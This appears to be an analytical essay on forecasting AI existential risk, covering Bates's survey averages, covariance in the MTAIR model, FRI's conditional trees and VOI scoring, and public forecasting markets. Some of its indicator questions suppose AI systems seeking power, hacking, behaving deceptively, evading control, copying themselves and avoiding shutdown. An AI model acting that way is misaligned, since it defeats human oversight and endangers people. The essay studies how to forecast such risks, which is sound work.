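Bates got 1.6% by using the geometric mean of the odds. This method divides each probability by one minus itself, multiplies the *n* results together, takes the *n*th root, and converts that root back into a probability. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 products was 9.65%, so the choice of average decided whether his result was below the fund's 3% threshold.

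A bet shows which average to act on. Suppose your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and the bet pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, which would lead you to turn the bet down. Bates replied to such arguments that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean, and that any single number hides the distribution, which was his real subject. But his essay also claimed that the risk was almost an order of magnitude lower than most experts think, and that claim depends on the average he chose.

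### The covariance result

The MTAIR team reproduced the effect in its Analytica model of Carlsmith's premises. As the team widened the distributions around Carlsmith's six numbers, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean barely moved. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* explains this with the definition of covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. Writing E for the mean,

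cov(X, Y) = E[(X − E[X]) × (Y − E[Y])]

Multiplying out the brackets gives E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], and rearranging gives

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + cov(X, Y)

If X and Y are independent, their covariance is zero, so the mean of the product is the product of the means. The same reasoning extends to a third input if XY is treated as a single quantity. The width of the distributions therefore doesn't affect the mean of the product, as long as the inputs are independent and their means stay the same.

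The mean in the Analytica model fell very slightly because the team had fixed each input's median. With the type of distribution they used, an input's mean then moves towards 50% as the spread grows. When they fixed the inputs' means instead, the model's mean no longer fell.

Bates's survey confirms that adding uncertainty did not change the mean. When a commenter asked him to take the arithmetic mean of the answers to each question and multiply the six means, he got 9.74%. The mean of his 5,000 simulations was 9.65%, and he attributed the small difference to missing answers.

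The 18.7% in his table was higher because each line was a geometric mean of odds, which gives a lot of weight to answers such as 99.9%. He multiplied those means together to get the 18.7%, but he got the 1.6% by multiplying first and then averaging the products. He admitted that changing methods partway through was "a tiny bit naughty".

Whether adding uncertainty to the inputs raises or lowers the median of their product depends on the shape of the distributions the analyst chooses. The median usually falls, but the MTAIR team's claim that it falls whatever the shape is too strong. Suppose each of six independent inputs has a 90% chance of being 0.55 and a 10% chance of being 0.05, so that its mean is 0.5. All six are 0.55 in 53% of cases, so the median product is 0.55⁶, or 2.8%. With every input fixed at 0.5, the product would be 1.6%.

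### An example with six inputs

Suppose each of six inputs is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The table shows the resulting risk if catastrophe requires all six conditions to hold, and the risk if survival requires all six instead.

| Inputs | Catastrophe needs all six: mean | Catastrophe needs all six: median | Survival needs all six: mean | Survival needs all six: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
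| All fixed at 0.5 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 0.1 or 0.9, independently | 1.6% | 0.07% | 98.4% | 99.93% |
| 0.1 or 0.9, all the same | 26.6% | Anywhere from 0.0001% to 53% | 73.4% | Anywhere from 47% to 99.9999% |

In the second row, the typical combination has three inputs at 0.9 and three at 0.1, which gives 0.07%. More than half of the 1.6% mean comes from the one combination in 64 where every input is 0.9. In the third row, the inputs are either all 0.9 (0.9⁶ = 53%) or all 0.1 (0.1⁶ = 0.0001%), and the mean of these two results is 26.6%.

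Spreading out the inputs does not change the mean if they are independent. Reporting the median instead of the mean divides the conjunctive estimate by 21, and letting the inputs rise and fall together multiplies its mean by 17. The width of each distribution matters less than whether the analyst assumes independence and whether they report the mean or the median.

The table shows that independent uncertainty widens the framing effect if the analyst reports medians, because it lowers the conjunctive estimate and raises the disjunctive one. The MTAIR team calls this a paradox, since greater ignorance would make the world look safer under one framing and more dangerous under the other. If the analyst reports means, the gap stays at 97 points. Only correlation narrows it, to 47 points.

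The reversal requires a list like Soares's, in which survival depends on everything going right. Restating Carlsmith's premises as negations leaves every simulated product unchanged, although the team's article suggests that this would be enough to produce the reversal.

A person who conditions correctly gets the 26.6% without using any distributions. The first premise has a probability of 50%. If it is true, the inputs are nine times as likely to be 0.9 as 0.1, so the second premise has a probability of (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 82%. The third has a probability of 89% given the ones before it, and the last three have about 90% each. The product is 26.6%. The covariance is thus another way of representing a shared cause, such as how hard alignment is. If Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 already accounts for premises 1 to 4, an analyst who adds positive correlation will count the same dependence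 twice.

### Correlated answers

Bates listed correlation among his main weaknesses and called the method "incredibly brittle" to it. Picking each answer from a random respondent breaks any link between one person's answers. If the same people tend to be pessimistic throughout, the simulation pairs their high numbers with other people's low ones. A commenter suggested multiplying each respondent's own six answers instead, and Bates reported the results:

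| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the arithmetic mean. Bates thought an error of this size was tolerable when the inputs were uncertain by a factor of ten or more. That is fair for a rough order-of-magnitude estimate, but 17.3% is slightly above the fund's original 15%, so it gives the fund no reason to lower its estimate.

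Whether to keep the correlation depends on its source. If alignment might be hard in ways that affect several premises, the correlation belongs in the estimate. But if some respondents are pessimistic and give high answers to everything, mixing the answers might remove a bias. The survey results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The Analytica model also draws its inputs independently. The team fitted distributions to the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers and read the resulting curve as showing a 50% chance that an expert would put the risk below 1%. But the median of the reviewers' actual estimates was 9.15%. The simulated estimates are much lower, probably in large part because each one combines answers from reviewers who disagree.

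Besides the six premises, Bates asked his survey respondents for the overall probability that out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe. Their average direct answer was 23.2%, which he thought agreed well with the 18.7% in his table. But the 18.7% is a product of group averages, which few respondents might accept. When each person's own answers are multiplied together, and the products are averaged in the same way as the direct answers, the result is 2.3%, a tenth of the direct figure. Part of this gap may arise because a catastrophe could happen in ways the six premises don't cover, and a few very low answers can greatly reduce a geometric mean. When Bates removed extreme answers, including the lowest tenth for each question, the average of his simulations rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Even so, nothing in the survey suggests that adding uncertainty to each input reconciles people's direct answers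 with the probabilities implied by their answers to the six premises.

### Are there low-risk worlds?

Bates defended the distribution with the example of a house that seems to have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells the owner that the risk is 50% if a particular electrician did the wiring and 1% if someone else did. The owner should find out who did it, because the two cases call for different precautions. This is a good reason to look beyond the mean. For the same reason, Bates wanted more research into whether humanity could contain a dangerous AI, the premise he thought would reveal most about the level of risk.

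Bates's survey doesn't identify anything equivalent to Smith, however. One commenter imagined two respondents who both put the chance of catastrophe at 50%. The first thinks the outcome depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. The second thinks alignment is either very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. They disagree about whether low-risk worlds exist, but the survey records the same answer for both. The spread in Bates's results comes from differences between people, and treating it as a spread between possible worlds needs a separate argument.

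Another commenter pointed out that the same 10% risk can be described as an even chance of a 1% or 19% risk, or as a one-in-ten chance of a 99.1% risk and a 0.1% risk otherwise. Low-risk worlds make up half of the first distribution and 90% of the second. Their share depends on which uncertainty the analyst separates out, so framing affects the distribution as well as the single number.

### Changing the structure

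Critics also objected that Bates had used only a conjunctive model. One predicted that the same survey and analysis, with a list like Soares's, would give a much higher risk, and thought that result would be just as biased. Bates replied that he had found no disjunctive model with numbers, and that people who preferred one should publish it. His reply was reasonable as a description of the literature, but it doesn't support his broader claim that experts overestimate the risk because they neglect uncertainty. The same reasoning with a disjunctive model would imply that they underestimate it.

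He did test a shorter chain, made by merging some of the premises. Very low risks became less common, while the geometric mean hardly changed. The test checks the simulation's arithmetic, but it can't show how people would respond to a shorter list, because he reused their answers to the longer one.

In a second essay about structural assumptions, Bates allowed a solution to alignment and an AI catastrophe to happen in either order, with uncertain dates for both, and the estimated risk fell by about a third.

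## How do conditional question trees work, and how stable are their answers?

Nobody can check an estimated probability of human extinction in time to use the result. But forecasters can name earlier events that would change their estimates, and people will know within a few years or decades whether those events happened. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, developed a method based on this idea between May 2022 and October 2023. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and the results of applying it to AI.

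A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network of forecasting questions whose answers would change the probability of one long-run outcome. The question about that outcome is called the ultimate question, U. In this study, U was whether the human population will fall below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. The nearer-term questions are called indicator questions, each written c.

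The purpose was to find informative questions, not to produce a better probability of extinction. A tree can't improve that probability by itself, because each forecaster brings it to the exercise and the branches have to average back to it:

P(U) = P(c) × P(U | c) + P(¬c) × P(U | ¬c)

Here ¬c means that the indicator event doesn't happen. If a forecaster's 1% partly reflects how the question was first presented to them, the tree divides that 1% between its branches without removing the framing effect.

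The links in a tree don't have to be causal either. FRI didn't ask its interviewees whether an indicator would bring extinction closer or only be a sign that it was close, so the trees can't show what would happen if a government prevented the indicator event.

### From an interview to a question

FRI interviewed 21 experts, most of them specialists in AI risk, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. It found the experts through its funder and its own contacts, and they were unusually worried. Thirteen of the 21 put the probability of extinction above 10%, while the median specialist in the tournament had put it at 3%.

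The interviewer asked for the interviewee's probability of extinction, then asked which event with at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 would raise it most. The interviewee thought of several candidates, chose the best and estimated the probability of extinction if it happened. They usually repeated this for two later dates, so each tree followed a single series of increasingly alarming events. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose question ended up among the most valuable. Even so, interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events over milder, more likely ones, and FRI suspected that its own technique had encouraged this.

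The interviews produced 75 questions, some of which remained rough notes. FRI's staff turned notes into questions with exact conditions, which changed some of them a good deal. One expert had imagined AI shutting many people out of an important part of public life, as a blacklist would, followed by a response too weak to fix it. The finished question asks whether any one of five events will happen by 2030. Two of these are AI systems freezing the assets of 1% of a country's people for a year and AI systems keeping 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. The other three concern travel, internet access, and housing or jobs. The question no longer requires a weak response, and a government using AI to enforce its own travel ban might well qualify. These changes make the event less alarming and more likely than the one the expert described.

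The question about mass deaths has the opposite structure, because three things must all be true by 2050. AI must kill more than a million people within a year, no human in control may have intended it, and a panel of experts must find that the world's response has reduced the chance of a repeat by less than 10%. The choice between conjunctive and disjunctive framings therefore also arises in the definitions of the indicators. The writers moved thresholds or dropped conditions when an event looked too improbable or too probable, because a forecaster learns little from an answer that was nearly certain beforehand.

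### What an answer is worth

FRI compared the questions by their value of information (VOI), which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to an indicator question to change their belief about the ultimate question:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U | c) ‖ P(U)) + P(¬c) × KL(P(U | ¬c) ‖ P(U))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new probability *p* is from an old one *q*:

KL(p ‖ q) = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

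The divergence comes from the logarithmic score, under which a forecaster loses more points the less probability they gave to what happened. It is the number of points you would expect to gain by switching from *q* to *p* if *p* is right, and it is zero when the two are equal.

The most informative question possible would settle U completely. Its VOI would equal the entropy of U, a measure of how uncertain the forecaster is at the start:

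H(U) = −P(U) × ln P(U) − [1 − P(U)] × ln[1 − P(U)]

Dividing a question's VOI by this entropy gives its VOI as a percentage of the maximum possible. Without this step, people who start out nearly certain that extinction won't happen would give every question a tiny score.

Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance and an indicator a 10% chance, and would raise extinction to 5% if the indicator happened. FRI's survey collected only these three numbers, since they determine the fourth. Futures with the indicator account for 0.1 × 5% = 0.5 points of the 1%. The other 0.5 points are spread over the remaining 90% of futures, so the probability of extinction without the indicator is 0.56%. The divergence is 0.0413 for a yes and 0.0012 for a no, which gives

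VOI = (0.1 × 0.0413) + (0.9 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0052

The entropy of a 1% probability is 0.0560, so this question's score is about 9.3% of the maximum. The table compares the question with three other indicators for the same forecaster.

| Probability of the indicator | Extinction if it happens | Extinction if it doesn't | Percentage of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.56% | 9.3% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.996% | 0.07% |
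| 50% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 0.503% | 44% |

An indicator that would raise the probability of extinction to 5% gets a very low score if it has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. But rare events can also get the highest scores. In the first and last rows, half of the forecaster's total risk comes from cases where the indicator occurs, yet the rare indicator scores nearly five times as high because its occurrence would settle whether extinction happens. Anyone who believes that much of the risk depends on a single rare, decisive event will therefore give that event a very high score.

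VOI also measures how much someone expects to change their mind, whether or not the change would be justified. Someone who believed a coin toss could predict catastrophe would give the toss a high VOI.

### Rating the questions

Rating all 75 questions at 20 minutes each would have taken each person 25 hours, so FRI first filtered them quickly. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. They had recently debated at length with experts who were more worried about AI, which *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes. Five people who knew the worried experts well stood in for them and ranked the questions as they thought the experts would.

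FRI chose 13 questions to be rated at greater length. Most had done well in the filter, but two were popular questions from forecasting websites, and it picked two at random from those that both groups had put in the bottom half. The superforecasters rated all 13 in the main survey, in July 2023. Eleven experts each rated three or six, and no question had more than six expert ratings. In a later survey, seven superforecasters rated eight more website questions and two interview questions that the filter had removed. Across the two surveys, FRI could compare 13 interview questions with ten from the websites.

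Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher with the superforecasters than every website question. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the website questions (p = .025; chance alone would produce so large a difference about one time in 40). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10).

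The ninefold advantage applies to interview questions that passed a filter, so it would be wrong to expect it from any question an expert suggests. Most of the interview questions were selected partly because the same superforecasters, or the people standing in for the experts, had already judged them informative. FRI picked the website questions for their popularity, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that nobody had written those to predict extinction. The two interview questions from the bottom half averaged 0.14% of the maximum, about the same as the ten website questions, which averaged 0.12%. An organisation that needs a few good indicators can still reasonably prefer the interviews.

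The interviews also seem to have produced questions nobody had thought to write. An FRI researcher compared 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment with the questions already on the websites and found that only two were wholly or mostly covered. That is one person's judgment, but it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to estimate tiny probabilities.

### How much depended on one forecaster

These four indicators did well with the superforecasters, and FRI later combined them into a full tree:

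| Indicator | Average probability | Average factor by which it multiplies the risk of extinction | Average percentage of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 6% | 23 | 6.3% |
| By 2030, AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 16% | 13 | 3.6% |
| By 2050, developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 38% | 2.4 | 1.6% |
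| By 2030, experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap within 70 years | 39% | 1.9 | 1.4% |

None of the eight respondents gave a factor close to the average of 13 for the second indicator. One gave the event a probability of 0.5% and said that it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, a hundredfold increase. The other seven gave the event an average probability of 18%, and their factors averaged about 1. The formula scores the first person's answers at 25% of the maximum, so the other seven's scores must have averaged about 0.5%. A single respondent also largely determined the score for mass deaths.

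A 0.5% chance of a 10% risk is 0.05%, which is half of this forecaster's total estimate of extinction. If AI hasn't shut anyone out of anything by 2030, they should therefore halve that estimate, even though they were already 99.5% sure of this outcome. They may not have noticed that their answers imply this, though perhaps they would accept it. FRI could have found out by asking for P(U | ¬c) directly instead of calculating it.

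The ninefold result doesn't depend entirely on this person. Leaving out their score for the second indicator lowers the average for the seven interview questions about 2030 from 1.2% to 0.8%, still about six times the average for the website questions. The ranking of individual questions is much less secure, because none of the differences between them was statistically significant for either the superforecasters or the experts after a correction for the number of comparisons.

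The superforecasters had also answered most of these questions in the quick filter, about two months earlier, so FRI could see how stable their scores were. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between a person's quick score and their later one was 0.03, practically none. The forecaster who scored the second indicator at 25% had given it 1.8% in the filter, and the same person's score for the pathogen question fell from 43% to 1.2%. FRI had rewritten the pathogen question in the meantime, but not the second indicator. Every superforecaster gave a score of zero in the filter to a question about whether revenue from deep learning would keep doubling every two years, but it came second among the 2030 questions in the main survey.

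The correlation for the later questions was much higher, at 0.99, but this may overstate their stability. One extreme score that repeats can make a correlation almost perfect, and the same respondent's opinion seems to have raised the mass-deaths question's score both times. For most of the other later questions, the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.4. These low correlations may partly reflect how quickly the filter was done, since a minute's thought is a poor guide to what someone will think after 20 minutes.

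The choice of average also determined which questions FRI kept. FRI ranked the superforecasters' answers by the median in the filter and by the mean afterwards. Even in the filter, the mass-deaths question had the highest mean of the later questions, but FRI removed it along with one other, then brought both back for the extra survey. One person's strong opinion in a group of eight can dominate the mean while barely affecting the median. McCaslin and colleagues defend the mean because in such a small sample one unusual opinion may represent a real faction. That's possible, but if the forecaster who moved from 1.8% to 25% represents a faction, that faction's opinion changed within two months.

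The filter was even less reliable at predicting the experts' scores. For the 2030 questions, the stand-ins' rankings had a strong negative correlation with those scores. The experts' second-highest-rated question, about AI systems that buy goods without human involvement, was one FRI had drawn at random from the bottom half. The 62 or so interview questions that nobody rated at length may therefore include several that the experts would have preferred to the ones they saw.

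### Sixteen scenarios and a higher estimate

Rating indicators one at a time doesn't show how they combine. If AI has already killed a million people, a report that it also seeks power may add little. FRI therefore ran another survey in February and March 2024, with a follow-up in May. Four yes-or-no indicators have 16 possible combinations of answers. Seven of the superforecasters estimated the probability of each combination, then the probability of extinction if it occurred. Their worksheets showed their earlier answers and the overall probability of extinction that their new ones implied.

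By the group's averages, the probability of extinction rises to 10.7 times its starting value if all four events happen and falls to 0.3 times that value if none do. A policymaker would want these answers, but they require many estimates. Each person had to supply 15 probabilities for the combinations of events (the 16th follows, because they add up to 100%) and 16 for extinction. The total of 31 is the same as for the full joint distribution over five yes-or-no variables, so the tree lacks the main advantage of a Bayesian network, which is that it can need fewer probabilities. Adding a fifth event would raise the total to 63.

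The average probability of extinction was 0.25% in the main survey and 0.94% in this one. This almost fourfold rise needs explaining, because nearly all the respondents were the same and the ultimate question hadn't changed.

Part of the rise in the average came from two forecasters who changed their minds. One went from 1% to 4.2% and the other from 0.1% to 0.4%, while the other five kept their earlier numbers. Averaged over the seven forecasters, the larger change adds 0.46 points, about two-thirds of the whole rise.

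McCaslin and colleagues suggest that two of the seven forecasters may have changed their estimates because of events in the intervening months or because they had thought through the scenarios. Neither explanation is obviously right, since all seven lived through the same months and filled in the same worksheet, and five didn't change their estimates. For a study of framing, the exercise is the more interesting possibility. Support theory predicts that spelling out the ways an event could happen makes it seem more probable, and a forecaster whose 16 answers implied more risk than their earlier estimate could see the discrepancy. To separate the two explanations, FRI would have needed a second group that gave a new probability of extinction on the same dates without working through any scenarios.

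The group could also have raised the estimate by spreading probability too evenly across the 16 combinations, which would give too much weight to the worst ones, but the published averages show little sign of this. The group gave a 2.8% chance that both the pathogen and mass-deaths events would happen. Multiplying the events' separate probabilities from the earlier surveys, 39% and 6%, gives 2.3%, and a modest positive correlation between the events would explain the difference.

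The changed sample can't account for much either. The eight estimates in the main survey averaged 0.25%, so they must have added up to about 2 percentage points. Whichever forecaster dropped out, the other seven estimates would have averaged between 0.16% and 0.29% if no one had revised them.

Adding the two revisions brings the seven forecasters' average to between about 0.65% and 0.8%. The remaining gap to 0.94% probably comes from how FRI built the group's tree. FRI averaged the probabilities of each scenario, separately averaged the probabilities of extinction in that scenario, and multiplied the two averages.

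### Averaging the parts separately

A case with two forecasters and one indicator shows what can go wrong. For simplicity, suppose both believe that extinction can happen only if the indicator event occurs.

| | Probability of the indicator | Extinction if it happens | Overall probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Second forecaster | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
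| Averages of the first two columns, multiplied | 25.5% | 25.5% | 6.5% |

Both forecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.5%, but the tree built from their averages gives 6.5%, thirteen times as much. The gap arises because the forecaster who thinks the event less likely also thinks it more dangerous, so the two estimates have a negative covariance. When Good Judgment's superforecasters answered Carlsmith's premises, combining the group's answers premise by premise gave a result that was too low. In FRI's tree, the result was probably too high.

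There is a general reason to expect a negative covariance between an indicator's probability and the probability of extinction given that indicator. Their product can't exceed the forecaster's total probability of extinction. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance and the indicator a 50% chance can't consistently go above 2% for extinction given the indicator, but could go up to 100% if they gave the indicator a 1% chance. Forecasters often broke this rule at first, and the survey prompted them to revise, which pushes the two numbers in opposite directions. The covariance won't be negative for every group and every question, because people with a higher estimate of extinction may also give higher numbers for both parts.

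The remedy is to multiply each forecaster's probability for the indicator by their probability of extinction if it happens, and only then average across forecasters. Each forecaster in the table gives a 0.5% chance that the indicator happens and extinction follows, so the average is also 0.5%. Dividing that by the average probability of the indicator, 25.5%, gives a group estimate of about 2% for extinction if the indicator happens. This is the same as weighting each person's conditional answer by the probability they gave to the condition. The weighting makes sense because, if the indicator does happen, that counts against the person who thought it almost impossible. For the indicator about AI shutting people out, the forecaster with the hundredfold increase would have about 0.4% of the total weight, compared with an eighth in a simple average.

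The order of averaging affects the experts' figures too. On average, they put the probability of extinction at 17% and the probability of the same indicator at 37%, and said that the indicator would multiply the risk by 1.9. Putting those three averages into the VOI formula gives about 10% of the maximum, but the average of the experts' individual scores was 1.3%. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the two calculations can give quite different results. Anyone who reads the experts' diagram without that warning will think the indicator much more informative than the experts did.

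### The questions in public

FRI opened some of its questions to the public in August 2024. *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the forecasting website Metaculus, contains the ultimate question, four indicators and four conditional pairs. In each pair, forecasters estimate the probability of extinction if an indicator happens and if it doesn't. The indicators are the first three in the table above and the one about deep-learning revenue. FRI also put the questions on Manifold, a site where people trade on forecasts with play money.

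Few people took part, and their answers differ widely. The indicator about AI shutting people out is on both Metaculus and Manifold as *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* By January 2025, 16 forecasters had answered it on Metaculus, and the community forecast was 7.9%. On Manifold, the price was 34% in December 2025, apparently with five traders, and had been the same in March. In the original study, the superforecasters said 16% and the experts 37%.

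Public forecasts were closer to each other on power-seeking. For the question *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, Metaculus' forecast was 70% in October 2024 and Manifold's price was 66% in May 2025, both well above the superforecasters' 38%.

The question about mass deaths was a conjunction in the study but a conditional in its public version. In the study, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that AI kills over a million people *and* the response is inadequate. Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) covers only whether the response will be inadequate once the deaths have happened, and its 22 forecasters had reached 69% by December 2024. Someone could accept both numbers by putting the chance of the deaths at about 9%, since 69% of 9% is about 6%. Comparing the 69% directly with the 6% could wrongly suggest that the public was ten times as worried.

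The conditional prices on Manifold don't fit together. In May 2026, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* had these prices for extinction:

| Indicator | Extinction if it happens | Extinction if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out by 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | 13% | 5% |

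Each row divides up the same probability of extinction, so the rows should all imply the same total. The last row implies at most 13%, whatever the chance that revenue keeps doubling. The middle row implies 34% if the chance of a shutdown is 66%, as it was on Manifold a year earlier. Only two people seem to have traded in this market, so the prices are poor evidence of what people believe about AI. They do show that a website can display a set of conditional forecasts that no consistent person could hold. FRI's survey checked each forecaster's answers for consistency, but a public market has no such check unless traders provide it.

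### Would forecasters change their minds as they predicted?

McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the participants again once the 2030 questions have answers. If a forecaster said that an event would raise their estimate from 1% to 5% and the event happens, their new estimate should be near 5%, unless other news has changed it. This would be the first real test of the trees. Nobody yet knows how accurate people's conditional forecasts are.

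In May 2026 the Manifold market still had prices for both answers to each indicator. When the answers come, an event may satisfy a question's wording without being the event the expert had in mind. One interviewee pictured an AI system doing something bad after its release, and an investigation finding that it wasn't a mistake. The finished question about deception can also be satisfied if a leading lab publicly reports, by 2030, that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. The lab could meet that condition by publishing results from its own tests of an unreleased system that had harmed nobody.

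The power-seeking question has a similar difficulty. It resolves as yes if an AI system that cost more than $5 million does something like hacking on its own, for instance, and developers then try to disable or destroy it. Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's computers during a test, and its developer stops the test, adds safeguards and goes on using the same model. Whoever resolves the question has to decide whether stopping one run counts as disabling the system. A forecaster who had promised to double their estimate might reasonably leave it unchanged after such a mild case. An outside observer would then struggle to tell whether the forecaster had failed to follow their own tree or the question didn't match what they meant.

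Even the direction of an update can depend on the wording. The experts in this study thought that AI shutting people out of public life would make extinction more likely. This surprised a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, because such a warning might frighten governments into acting and so reduce the risk. The institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each question, and that they might not expect this kind of harm to provoke a useful reaction. When it asked a largely overlapping group about warnings in which AI kills many people or does great damage, the group lowered its estimate of the risk.

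## Do conditional questions explain why forecasters disagree about AI risk?

A conditional tree records what would change a forecaster's mind, and the same kind of question might also explain why two forecasters disagree. Suppose one expects AI systems to evade their developers' control by 2030 and the other doesn't, but both would think extinction more likely if it happened. They then disagree about extinction partly because they disagree about whether AI systems will evade control, and that part of the dispute will be settled by 2030.

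*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how FRI tested this idea in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would bring them closer. Eleven participants were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in FRI's earlier tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists whom FRI expected to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. FRI found this concerned group partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because FRI chose people who disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

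The ultimate question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. Over eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts, argued online and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

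| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate itself seems to have done little to narrow the gap. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

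### How much of the gap would an answer close?

The participants and FRI's staff came up with about 250 ideas for indicator questions, and FRI turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. All but one had a deadline of 2030.

FRI scored each question by the expected change in disagreement between two forecasters, which it calls the value of discrimination. The score uses the same divergence, KL, as the VOI formula. If two people give the ultimate question probabilities *a* and *b*, their disagreement is

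D(a, b) = KL(a ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ a)

This equals the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the difference between the logarithms of their odds, so a disagreement between 0.1% and 10% counts for more than one between 40% and 50%. The expected change is then

D(now) − [w × D(if yes) + (1 − w) × D(if no)]

where *w* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the indicator, the geometric mean of their odds. A positive score means that the answer should bring them closer.

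The best question asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would reach a particular conclusion by the end of 2030. It would have to find that the most advanced models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, 49 had this as their best question for 2030, counting a quick version of it. These are the answers of the pair with the median score, whom FRI calls Blake and Yael:

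| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability is 22%, and the expected fall in disagreement is 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues apply this percentage to the gap and report that the gap would shrink from 22.7 points to 21.48. But the 5.35% is measured on the logarithmic scale. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7, so learning the answer should narrow the gap by about one point.

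A yes answer would push Blake and Yael further apart. They still expect to end up closer together, because a no is more likely and would make Yael less worried.

If two forecasters give an indicator the same probability, they can't expect its answer to narrow the gap between them. Each forecaster's branches average back to their current estimate, so the expected gap equals the current one, or exceeds it if they would swap places after one of the answers. The expected value of D can't fall either. Yael, who gives the indicator 31.5%, should expect practically no narrowing, while Blake, who gives it 15%, should expect the gap to fall to 20.9 points. All the expected convergence comes from their disagreement about what METR will find. In another pair, the sceptic gave the METR question 1% and the concerned participant gave it 55%, and its answer would close 23% of their disagreement.

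The group results fit this. On three questions, the two groups gave the same median probability for the indicator, and the median pair expected no convergence from any of the three. A low score therefore doesn't show that an indicator is irrelevant, because both people in a pair may think it matters a great deal and still make the same prediction about it.

Forecasters may also disagree about what an event would mean for AI risk. The only question with a later deadline asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%. Ten participants said that such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Some saw the growth as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign of how dangerous AI was becoming. The median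 pair expected to disagree about 5% more once they knew the answer.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the near-term indicators they examined don't explain most of the disagreement. Their evidence supports this well for each question on its own. But they didn't ask how forecasters would respond to several answers at once, so the combined effect is unknown. Ten questions that each close 5% of a gap might together close a large part of it, or little more than 5% if they all measure the same thing.

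The conditional forecasts were also unstable. One question asked whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant would put the probability of catastrophe at 37% if the answer turned out to be yes. In the one-hour version the figure was 17%, below the group's starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. People may also be bad at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to change their estimates very little, yet one of them lowered their estimate from 60% to 30% during the project, partly because public attention seemed to make coordination more likely.

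### Different evidence for different groups

The table shows how informative the median member of each group found eight indicators, as a percentage of the maximum possible VOI.

| Indicator, by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
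| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| METR finds the dangerous abilities (one-hour version) | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
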